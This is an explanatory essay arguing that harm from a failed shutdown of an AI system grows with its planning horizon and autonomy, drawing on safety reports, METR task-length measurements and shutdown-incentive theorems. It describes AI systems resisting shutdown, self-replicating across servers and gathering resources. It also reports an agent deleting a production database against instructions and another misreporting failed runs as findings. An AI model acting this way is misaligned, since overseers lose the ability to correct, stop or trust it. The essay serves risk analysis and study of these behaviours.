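# Why harm from an AI system that cannot be stopped grows with its planning horizon and autonomy

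## The argument and the terms it uses

If people try to switch off an AI system and fail, the damage is larger and harder to undo the further ahead the system plans and the longer it acts without human approval. This is the conclusion of an argument in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. The argument is about how bad a failed shutdown would be, not how often shutdowns will fail, which experts disagree about widely.

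### Basic terms

An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a task by taking a series of actions with tools, such as running code or using websites. A chatbot drafts an email for a person to send, while an agent with access to the mail account sends it itself. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) stress that because agents act directly, their failures can do harm before a human has any chance to step in.

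The argument depends on two properties of an AI system. Its *planning horizon* is how far into the future it considers consequences when choosing an action. Its *autonomy* is the extent to which it acts without a human approving, correcting or directing its steps.

Every such system is built around a trained model, which consists of a file of numbers called the *model weights*. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. *Shutdown* means stopping a system from acting, whether by ending its program, cutting power to its computers or withdrawing its passwords. Ending one running program does not affect copies of the file elsewhere.

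A system is *misaligned* when it pursues something other than what its developers and users intend, which does not require malice. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe in the Safety Report, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It had learned to navigate well, but to the wrong destination. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that ordinary malfunctions can also cause problems, and the argument covers both malfunctions and misalignment.

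The Safety Report defines *loss of control* as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It can happen actively, when systems undermine the people overseeing them, or passively, when people rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose control. A failed shutdown can be a much smaller event, and some last ten minutes.

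### The argument in steps

The argument has five premises:

1. A system that plans further ahead and needs fewer approvals can complete more consequential plans.
2. A longer planning horizon raises what a system gains by staying on and by gathering resources.
3. Harm accumulates until someone intervenes, sometimes at a growing rate.
4. Some of that harm is irreversible: no later effort can undo it, or only at a cost nobody could pay.
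5. Self-replication, resource acquisition and delegation make a stop later, less complete or more expensive.

The conclusion is that the harm from a failed shutdown grows with the system's planning horizon and autonomy.

Premise 5 uses three more terms. *Self-replication* means that a system makes a working copy of itself that runs independently of the original. *Resource acquisition* means that a system gains money, computing power, access rights or influence beyond what came with its task. *Delegation* means that people give tasks, decisions or authority to an AI system and stop handling them themselves.

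In a hypothetical case, two AI agents buy supplies for a manufacturer. The owner wants reliable deliveries at a fair price, but both agents have learned only to make the bill as small as possible. One plans a day ahead and asks a manager to approve each order. The manager sees the first odd cancellation and switches the agent off. The other plans a year ahead and can sign contracts alone. By the time the quarterly accounts look strange, it has dropped suppliers whose trust took the owner ten years to win, and some of them will not come back. Both agents have the same fault, but the second agent's longer planning horizon and greater autonomy let it do more damage before anyone noticed, including more that the owner cannot repair.

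Premise 2 gives a reason why such an agent might work against a shutdown. By the measure that guides each agent's choices, the first would lose at most a day of savings if switched off, and the second would lose a year of savings. "Gain" here means a better result by that measure and does not imply that the agent wants to live. Premise 5 applies if the owner has meanwhile let the purchasing staff go, because switching the agent off would then halt the factory.

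The conclusion describes a tendency when other things are equal, and other factors often matter more than planning horizon and autonomy. The Safety Report (Bengio et al.) lists three features of a system's surroundings that affect how severe a loss of control could be: how critical the systems it works with are, what it can reach, and what it has permission to do. An agent that plans an hour ahead and runs part of a power grid could do far more damage than one that plans a year ahead on a laptop with no network connection. Premise 1 is also neutral by itself. Long plans that nobody has to approve are a large part of what makes agents useful, and they are dangerous only when the plan is bad.

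### How bad and how likely

The Safety Report's glossary defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. If *p* is the probability that an attempt to stop a system fails, and *H* is the harm if it does, the expected harm per attempt is *p* × *H*. The argument's conclusion is that *H* grows with the system's planning horizon and autonomy.

Premises 1, 3 and 4 affect *H* directly. Premise 2 mainly affects *p*, because a system with more to gain from staying on has more reason to evade a stop. It also affects *H* through the resources the system gathers in the meantime. Premise 5 affects both, because a stop is more likely to miss something when there is a second copy, and whatever it misses can go on doing harm.

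The harm from a failed shutdown, *H*, and the probability of that failure can move in opposite directions. Suppose a company lets an agent work unattended for longer, which raises *H* from $10 million to $100 million, while better monitoring cuts the probability of failure from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. The expected harm stays at $100,000 per attempt. The argument's conclusion still holds because *H* has grown tenfold, so pointing to the better monitoring does not refute it. Likewise, showing that *H* is enormous does not show that failure is likely. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the practical reason for keeping the two separate: people tend to dismiss improbable events as unrealistic, yet an improbable event can deserve just as much worry if it is very severe.

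### Too late, incomplete, or too costly to use

How much harm a shutdown can prevent depends on the *intervention delay*, the time from the first harmful action until the system has stopped. People spend this time noticing the problem, deciding what to do and carrying out the stop. Stix and colleagues mention a coding system that wiped an entire production database, the live data a service runs on, despite explicit instructions to change nothing. Regaining control of the system was simple, but it had already deleted the data.

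A shutdown can be incomplete in two ways. Engineers may end the program on one machine while a copy runs on another, or they may stop every copy but leave running a process the system started. Stix and colleagues separate these problems in their notion of *persistence*, the difficulty of interrupting a harm. People have to keep the system from acting further and also halt the process it has begun, which they compare to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall. Repairing the harm already done, like standing the fallen dominoes back up, is a separate task that belongs with premise 4.

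Sometimes the switch works but nobody uses it. If a bank has handed payment processing to an AI system and no longer employs anyone who can do it by hand, the managers may judge that a day without payments is worse than another day of the system's errors. They may be right each day, while the total damage grows. This also counts as a failed shutdown, because the system keeps acting as it would if the switch were broken.

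"Unstoppable" is a matter of degree. Stopping a system may take ten minutes, may take several companies a month, or may never succeed. Stix and colleagues divide this range into three categories. A *deviation* does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. A *bounded* loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. A *strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as their example. To mark off deviations, they use about $1.4 billion in economic damage, an inflation-adjusted version of the threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security set for national-level events.

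Official definitions draw the line at different points in this range. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and by that wording the deleted database arguably counts as a loss of control. It does not count under the 2025 edition of the Safety Report, which required that there be no clear path to regaining control. Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left open whether a case would count if recovery was possible but extremely difficult and costly. The main text of the 2026 edition includes such cases. The later wording better suits an argument about how the cost of failure grows, because it makes cost part of the definition of losing control.

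Stix and colleagues think harms that take longer to interrupt end up larger. They cite studies of blackouts, heatwaves, recessions and banking crises in which longer events did more economic damage. They have little evidence about AI itself. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of which were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. They then used that cost to measure both severity and persistence, so the two necessarily rise together on their chart. The comparison with blackouts and banking crises is reasonable, but it is their only support for applying the claim to AI.

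### From Wiener's bottle factory to copies on other servers

The worry about stopping a machine too late is older than modern AI. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued against the belief that people can interfere with a machine whenever they like because they made it. He argued that machines work faster than people, so people may criticize what a machine is doing long after the criticism could have helped. He compared the human overseer to a driver who brakes only after the car has hit a wall.

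Wiener thought people would fail to stop a machine mainly because they would not know in time that they should. Some patients with ataxia have sound muscles but cannot stand, because they cannot sense their bodies' position. Similarly, people with a working off switch lack the information to use it: "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". In his most everyday example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner, who learns only from the pile of unsaleable bottles that production should have stopped six months earlier.

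The factory does not resist its owner, make copies of itself, or have a plan that the owner's intervention would spoil. Premise 3 is enough to ruin the owner, so this kind of harm is possible even if, as critics reply, today's systems have no drive to preserve themselves. The factory also shows that an overseer can fall behind for reasons other than the system's speed. The owner could see the bottles being made, but the evidence that nobody would buy them arrived late. A system with a long planning horizon can produce the same lag on a larger scale, because the results by which people would judge its plan may be months away.

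*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a paper by 25 researchers that *Science* published in May 2024, supplies most of what Wiener's account lacks. It describes autonomous systems that pursue undesirable goals and, to avoid human intervention, copy themselves across servers around the world as computer worms do. Such systems might also acquire money, win people's trust and influence decision-makers. People could also hand AI systems influence without any scheming by the systems. Once AI systems are faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and militaries may have to deploy them widely and cut back on checking their decisions, or lose to competitors that do. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues warn that this could end in an irreversible loss of control, in which human intervention no longer has any effect.

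This covers nearly all of premise 5, and its outcome is premise 4. The source is a short consensus paper that reasons about what future systems could do, and it does not try to measure how much worse each of these routes would make a failure. It discusses autonomy at length but planning horizon much less, mainly as an ability that developers should test for.

### How far experts disagree

Bengio and colleagues report in the Safety Report that expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control varies greatly. Some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others reject them, either because they expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Confidence in monitoring is a claim about *p*, so a person can hold it and still accept the whole argument about *H*. Doubt about abilities is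 also doubt that the argument applies, because a system that cannot carry out a long plan does not satisfy premise 1.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people who work on or study AI whether "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Thirty-five per cent agreed. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.93, people in industry 2.71 and AI safety researchers 1.29. Those who agreed also tended to think that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own. The sample is weak because only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and the safety researchers were a small group drawn mostly from one fellowship programme. The word "always" also means that someone who thinks shutdowns will nearly always work could easily reject the statement.

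Evidence about what current systems can do goes out of date quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged in the Safety Report that agents could not yet operate alone for as long as a loss of control would require, but noted that the length of task they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a July 2026 update from Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI), repeats the judgement that existing abilities are insufficient and calls assessing the risk of losing control "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". It also reports that some agents already earn money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running.

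## Planning horizon, task length and autonomy are different things

Bengio and colleagues judged that agents could not yet operate alone for as long as a loss of control would require, which concerns autonomy. The seven-month doubling they reported is in task length. These are different because an agent can finish a long task in an hour or work alone for a month on short ones. Premise 1 is about planning horizon and autonomy, but most published measurements are of task length, so how far they support the premise depends on how task length is related to the other two.

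### Cases that separate them

*Task length* is how long a task would take a skilled human. *Unattended time* is how long a system acts between human checks. Planning horizon and autonomy keep their earlier meanings.

A chess engine that helps a player analyse a game may look twenty moves ahead, but it has no autonomy, because the player decides whether to make the moves it suggests. A simple trading program looks only a few seconds ahead, but it buys and sells all day without asking anyone. A coding agent on a week-long task may have to plan days ahead, because early design choices limit later ones, but its autonomy is limited if it must ask before each risky step. The table gives plausible values for these three systems and for an agent that drafts replies to customers overnight.

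| System | Planning horizon | Task length | Unattended time | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine used for analysis | The rest of the game | Hours for a hard position | Seconds | None |
| Trading program | Seconds | Under a minute per trade | A trading day | High |
| Coding agent that asks before risky steps | Days | A working week | Minutes to hours | Moderate |
| Agent drafting customer replies | One reply | Minutes per reply | A night | Low |

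The drafting agent works alone for ten hours but has little autonomy, because a clerk reads every reply before it goes out. If a trader watched the trading program's screen all day, the program's unattended time would fall to seconds, but it would still place every order without approval.

Long tasks do not always need long-range planning. An agent can do a week's worth of human work on a program by running one test at a time and fixing whatever each test shows to be broken, without looking past the next result. Conversely, a person can decide in ten minutes whether to sign a ten-year lease, even though most of what matters in that decision is years away.

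Planning horizon also differs from how long an action's effects last. An agent that deletes a database to clear an error message has a short planning horizon even if the company never recovers the data, because the later loss played no part in the agent's choice.

### How METR measures task length

The best-known measurements of task length come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time.

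To measure a task's length, METR times people doing it. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. If nobody has finished a task, METR uses an estimate. Agents then attempt every task several times, and software marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

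The next step is to fit a curve to each agent's results. In the version that METR used in early 2026, with about 230 tasks, an agent's chance of success on a task of length *t* is

*s*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*T*)^β)

where *T* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of *T* and β that best match the agent's record. When *t* equals *T*, the fraction is 1/2. If *T* is 12 hours and β is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. METR also reports an 80% time horizon, the length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

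According to METR, the time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a 40-hour time horizon might finish a task that takes a person 40 hours in a single day. METR also excludes work that people could easily split up. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, although an agent might work through them for weeks without supervision.

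The tasks are better defined than most jobs. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that software can check. The human times are for people new to the project, whom METR compares to a new hire or a freelancer. They would take longer than a colleague who knew the code.

By 2026 the best agents were also becoming too capable for the tasks used to measure them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR removed the publicly available tasks, the estimate fell to just over seven hours. Two months later METR was warning that its task suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

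The estimated growth rate of time horizons has proved more robust than the individual estimates. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the time humans take to complete the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the time horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems and found that tenfold increases do not always represent equal progress, since going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks.

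### What the November 2026 tests found

METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on 20 November 2026. In it, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present new results and add that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new task suite contains much longer tasks than the old one. Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about a working week. The length of task that the best models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold if it doubled every seven months. Most of the human completion times behind the new figures are estimates.

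METR also added tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on them. One task was to design evaluations of AI systems that METR could use in its own research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. METR rated the newest systems, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. METR has too few judgment tasks to say yet how fast the gap is closing.

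The research group Epoch AI ran a test closer to ordinary employment. It gave six models work that its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by hand as it would an employee's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of the six met the employee standard on any task, including the two models at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. In the previous round, the leaders, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the standard on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explained that this score still counts as failure because a manager would have sent all of that work back. However, Epoch had dropped one task from the test, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time. Epoch now partly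 automates that job.

Figures from inside AI companies show a larger gap. On 18 November, OpenAI published internal data on its coding agents in *Research acceleration* (2026), and Google has released some figures of its own. Naam (2026), an author and investor, used both in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to work out the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time on work that employees actually give them. Faisal puts Naam's results at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Naam then estimated METR-style time horizons for the same models from their benchmark scores, which were 33 and 41 times longer. His comparison depends on converting one kind of score into another, which critics have questioned, but the conversion error would have to be very large to close that gap.

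Given these results, a working-week time horizon is stronger evidence for premise 1 in software than in business strategy or politics. Agents can complete long pieces of work when software can check each part. They are weakest when the work involves other people, unclear goals and late results, as the plans that would do most damage in a company or a government do.

### Five levels of autonomy

Developers can change an agent's autonomy without changing the model at all. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement", and they call it a design decision separate from what the agent is capable of. They distinguish five levels by the role left to the user:

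1. As an *operator*, the user plans and does the work, and the agent helps when asked.
2. As a *collaborator*, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over at any moment.
3. As a *consultant*, the user gives advice and preferences, while the agent plans and does the work.
4. As an *approver*, the user decides whether the agent may go ahead when it asks for permission.
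5. As an *observer*, the user watches.

Feng and colleagues keep the model, its tools and its task fixed to show that the levels do not depend on capability. In their example, the user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy. At level 1 the user decides what to look up, and the agent suggests search terms. At level 2 they edit a plan together, and the user might hand over the reading but keep the data analysis. At level 3 the agent writes the plan and asks which literature to explore further. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way of taking over the work. At level 5 the user only observes, and can do little about behavior they dislike except switch the agent off, so a failed shutdown matters most there.

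The coding agent from the table is near level 4, even if it is as capable as a level 5 agent. Autonomy is also separate from access to tools. Feng and colleagues imagine a highly autonomous agent that runs constantly in the background with nobody watching, but can do very little because its only tool is a calculator.

Their definition is broader than the argument needs, because their "user" can be another AI agent. An agent that gets a second agent's approval for every step has low autonomy on their scale. But if no human sees any of those steps, the two agents together have high autonomy in the sense that matters for premise 1, because a fault they share will pass every check. The developers' figures that Naam used give the length of the tasks but not how often an employee checked on the agent, so they don't show where an agent falls on either scale.

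Approvals restrict long plans more than short ones. Suppose a reviewer has a 10% chance of catching each harmful step. A plan with one harmful step gets past review 90% of the time, a plan with ten about 35% of the time, and a plan with fifty about 0.5% of the time. An agent that needs no approval can attempt all fifty. The calculation assumes that the reviews are independent, which favors the reviewers, because someone who has accepted a misleading explanation for the first step may well accept it for the rest. Even so, removing approvals makes the most difference to agents that can carry out long plans, which is why premise 1 mentions planning horizon and approvals together. Proposals to cap autonomy rely on the same effect.

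### Accumulating error

Long plans give an agent more opportunities to go wrong. METR's 2025 account of the time horizon already observed that agents struggle more with stringing actions together than with the individual steps. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of this. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, measured in human working time. Its chance of reaching the end of a task of length *t* is then

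*s*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*)

with *T* again the 50% time horizon. Each additional stretch of length *T* halves the chance of success, just as a radioactive substance loses half of what remains in each half-life. For an agent with a 40-hour time horizon, the hourly risk is about 1.7%. It completes a 40-hour task half the time and an 80-hour task a quarter of the time. A 400-hour task, about ten working weeks, contains ten half-lives, so the agent finishes it about once in 1,000 tries.

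If Ord's model holds, premise 1 has little force for plans much longer than an agent's time horizon, because an agent could consider consequences years away and still almost never carry out enough of a plan to bring them about.

METR's own curve predicts a much higher success rate on the same task. METR put the 80% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly a tenth of its 50% time horizon. METR's curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale of task length, so an agent that succeeds 80% of the time at a tenth of its 50% time horizon succeeds 20% of the time at ten times that horizon. An agent with a 50% time horizon of 40 hours and a curve of that shape would finish one in five 400-hour tasks, about 200 times as many as Ord's model predicts.

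We cannot tell from the data which curve is right at such lengths, because METR's suite at the time had no tasks longer than 30 hours. But the data give some reason to think Ord's model is too pessimistic. If the risk were constant, the 80% time horizon would be about a third of the 50% one, or nearly four hours for Opus 4.6, but METR's fit gave a little over one hour. Some of this difference comes from occasional failures on very easy tasks, which flatten the whole curve. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% time horizon fell to nine hours and the 80% one rose to just over two, which is closer to Ord's ratio but still below it. Random errors in the human times also flatten the curve, so the remaining difference is only weak evidence that the risk falls as a task goes on.

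Ord's model also assumes that a mistake is final, though agents can correct errors they notice. Suppose the agent divides the 400-hour task into ten 40-hour stages, saves its work after each, and repeats any stage that fails. By Ord's formula, each stage succeeds half the time, so it takes two tries on average, and the whole task takes about 20 tries at a stage. An agent that restarted the whole task after each failure would need to start it about 1,000 times on average. Running many agents at once speeds up the work, since they can all attempt the same stage and pass on whichever result works.

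This reply holds only if the agent can tell when a stage has failed. In Epoch's October test, Hong and colleagues watched GPT-6 Astra run a pilot experiment on other models. It allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Being able to retry would not have helped, because the agent did not think anything had failed.

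Retrying a failed task does not always help. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the older model GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help only with the mixed third. Failed attempts also leave traces when they affect the outside world. An agent can run a faulty program a hundred times in private, but a bank will react to repeated suspicious transfers long before the hundredth.

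Error recovery therefore makes long plans workable mainly where agents can easily check their work and undo their mistakes, which is again easier in software than in most other fields. Where they can't, Ord's objection is strong today, but it weakens as time horizons lengthen. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months for another year, a 40-hour horizon would become a 400-hour one, and the agent would finish the ten-week task half the time even by Ord's formula.

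A low completion rate also protects less than it seems to. The buying agent in the manufacturer's case could have failed at its year-long plan in the tenth month, and the owner would still have lost the suppliers the agent had dropped in the first nine.

### An unpredictable world

Even an agent that never made a mistake would have to plan for a world it cannot predict. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman used this point to argue against an AI takeover in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022). In chess, looking further ahead keeps helping because the rules never change and nothing outside the board interferes. In business, politics and war, small surprises build up until a detailed plan for next year is little better than a rough one. Weather forecasting has a similar limit, because tiny measurement errors eventually swamp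 the forecast however powerful the computer. Barak and Edelman concluded that AI would have its greatest advantage in work with short horizons and quick feedback, and that an AI system with long-term goals would have no decisive advantage over people who used short-horizon AI systems as tools.

The November results are consistent with part of this. Models do best where software can check the answer. Newsroom America notes that the training method behind much of their progress in coding and mathematics is harder to apply where it takes a long time to confirm success. For example, an AI system cannot practise ten-year strategies thousands of times and see how each one turned out.

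Some long plans do not depend on detailed forecasts. A company that keeps cash in reserve does not need to know which emergency is coming, and an AI system can likewise take steps that would be useful in many different futures. Staying switched on is one such step, which is part of why a long horizon can create an incentive to avoid shutdown. Some events, such as contract expirations and scheduled software runs, are also easy to predict. An agent that knows a supplier's contract ends in eleven months can plan around that date without forecasting the economy.

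Barak and Edelman were also answering a more ambitious claim than premise 1, namely that a system with long-term goals could outcompete people equipped with good AI tools. Premise 1 compares one system with another and does not require either to defeat humanity. The buying agent did damage because it had a year-long plan and the authority to sign contracts, and it did not need to outwit its owner. Surprises along the way could have increased the damage as easily as reduced it.

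Their objection does show that looking further ahead brings diminishing returns. Extending a system's horizon from a day to a month may let it complete far more consequential plans, while extending it from ten years to twenty may add almost nothing in a field as unpredictable as politics. Premise 1 is therefore best supported for horizons of days to months and for predictable surroundings such as computer networks. Unpredictability limits the effects of autonomy much less. When events upset a plan, an agent that needs approval must show the revised plan to a human, who gets another chance to notice that something is wrong. A fully autonomous agent can revise the plan and continue without that review.

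## Why a longer planning horizon gives a system more reason to avoid being switched off

Suppose a step takes 10 units from a system now and gives it 1 unit in every later period. The units are whatever the system's choices aim to increase, such as dollars saved or facts discovered. The step produces a net gain only if the system counts more than ten later periods, so a system that looks five periods ahead skips it and one that looks twenty periods ahead takes it.

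A system with a fixed cut-off like this is a *finite horizon planner* in the terms of *Agent Design Space*, a textbook chapter whose example is a doctor planning two stages, a test and then a treatment. Many mathematical models let the future fade gradually instead. They use a *discount factor*, *g*, a number between 0 and 1. A unit next period counts as *g*, a unit the period after that as *g*², and so on. If the future is endless, the step returns

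*g* + *g*² + *g*³ + … = *g*/(1 − *g*)

The step is worth taking if this sum exceeds 10, which requires *g* to be more than 10/11, or about 0.91. If *g* is 0.9, the sum is only 9 units, even over an endless future.

### Paying to stay on

The same calculation applies when the step is meant to avoid shutdown. If a system earns 1 unit in every period it runs and nothing after people switch it off, staying on is worth *g*/(1 − *g*) units. By the system's own measure, a step that prevents shutdown is worth taking if the system loses less than that by taking it. Most steps would not be certain to prevent shutdown, so the last column of the table gives the largest loss worth accepting to cut the chance of shutdown by ten percentage points.

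| Discount factor *g* | To avoid a certain shutdown | To cut the chance by ten points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 unit | 0.1 units |
| 0.9 | 9 units | 0.9 units |
| 0.99 | 99 units | 9.9 units |
| 0.999 | 999 units | 99.9 units |

When interfering with its off switch is unlikely to succeed, a longer planning horizon can also give a system more reason to leave the switch alone, behave well and wait. If people are likely to notice the interference, it may raise the chance that they shut the system down for good, and a system with a long horizon has more to lose from that.

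Some systems gain nothing by staying on. A system whose only goal is to finish one document has no reason to keep running afterward. An agent whose goal is to save its owner money, no matter who achieves the savings, loses nothing if an equally good agent with the same goal takes over. But people who switch off a misaligned system usually want to replace it with one that has a different goal, which is a loss by the measure of the first system's goal.

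A long planning horizon gives a system reason to avoid being switched off only if the system can also predict a shutdown and affect it. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley illustrates the first condition with MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind. MuZero plans its moves, but it has not learned that people can switch it off, so its planning gives it no reason to stop them.

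### Instrumental goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued informally that self-preservation is likely to be an *instrumental goal*, one that a system pursues because it helps with some other goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explains why this requires no survival instinct. As Stuart Russell, one of its co-authors, puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A robot that doesn't value survival for its own sake may still have to avoid shutdown if shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal.

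In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the idea into a general thesis, *instrumental convergence*. Some intermediate goals would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations. He inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these intermediate goals.

Neither argument is much about time. A coffee-fetching robot's reason to stay on lasts only about five minutes. Joe Carlsmith accounts for time in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) by distinguishing *myopic* agents, whose goals concern only the near future, from non-myopic ones. A myopic agent is more likely to give up a kind of power once it has finished using it, while a non-myopic agent is more likely to keep it for a very long time. Carlsmith expects people to want non-myopic agents, because people and institutions have long-term objectives such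 as running factories. He also thinks that training on tasks with many sequential steps will probably produce non-myopic agents by default, though he allows that developers may find myopia easier to instil or check for than other properties.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Omohundro and Bostrom spoke of "most" or "a wide range of" goals without a way to count them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) provided one in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*. They used a *Markov decision process*, a standard model in which the world is a set of states, an agent moves between states by choosing actions, and a *reward function* gives each state a number. An *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that earns the highest possible total reward, discounted by *g*. Turner and colleagues kept the world fixed, varied the reward function, and measured how often the optimal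 policy avoids a given state, such as shutdown.

A simpler case shows the effect of the discount factor, *g*. An agent can either shut down permanently or enter a corridor that leads to ten rooms, any of which it can stay in forever. Every state, including shutdown, has a random reward between 0 and 1. If *g* is 0, the agent compares only the rewards of shutdown and the corridor, so it prefers shutdown for half of all reward functions. If *g* is close to 1, the corridor's one-time reward hardly matters, and the agent chooses the best of eleven permanent states. Shutdown is the best of these for only one in eleven reward functions, or 9%. The share of reward functions that favor shutdown falls steadily as *g* rises, to 30% when *g* is 0.5 and 13% when it is 0.9.

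Turner and colleagues found the same fraction, one in eleven, for a textbook navigation problem in which one of eleven squares represents shutdown. If the agent has to act to prevent a shutdown, doing so is optimal for ten-elevenths of reward functions in the far-sighted limit, however complicated the prevention is. This is because *g*/(1 − *g*) grows without bound, so any finite loss of reward is trivial compared with the reward from an endless future. They also proved that the effect disappears when *g* is 0.

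The 2019 result assumes that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. The final version, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), drops this assumption. Its result applies to any reward function and covers all the versions made by swapping which states get which rewards. If an agent maximizes its long-run average reward, at least as many of these versions favour avoiding shutdown as favour shutdown. In Pac-Man, for instance, being caught by a ghost leads to a single final screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even those unrelated to the game's score.

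This result supports premise 2 less directly than the paper's title suggests. It concerns an agent for which only the long run counts, and Turner and colleagues left for later work the extension to agents that discount the future slightly. It therefore does not show how quickly the incentive to avoid shutdown grows as the horizon lengthens from a day to a month. The result also concerns optimal policies, and they note that trained systems rarely have optimal policies in realistic tasks. They state that they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power.

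Turner later became much more critical. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his blog post about the theorem, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He said it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training. His follow-up work treats reward functions more realistically and does not assume optimal policies.

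### Thornley's shutdown button

Thornley models an agent that has already been trained, without assuming random reward functions, and asks what follows if the agent ranks possible outcomes consistently. People have a button that shuts the agent down. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent them from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it.

His first theorem covers cases where the agent loses nothing by interfering. An agent that meets six conditions will try to prevent the press if it ranks running above shutting down, and will try to cause the press if it ranks shutting down higher. One condition is that the agent thinks at least one step ahead. Another is *transitivity*, which means that if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.

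The second theorem suggests that a useful agent will often prefer that the button be pressed or that it not be pressed. Thornley imagines an agent whose job is to discover facts. It may run for a short or a long time and discover between zero and five facts, and for any given running time it prefers more facts. There are therefore 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run. Suppose the agent is indifferent between three facts in a short run and two in a long run. It must then prefer four facts in the short run to two in the long one. By this reasoning, it can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other, and influencing the button could help it get the run it prefers.

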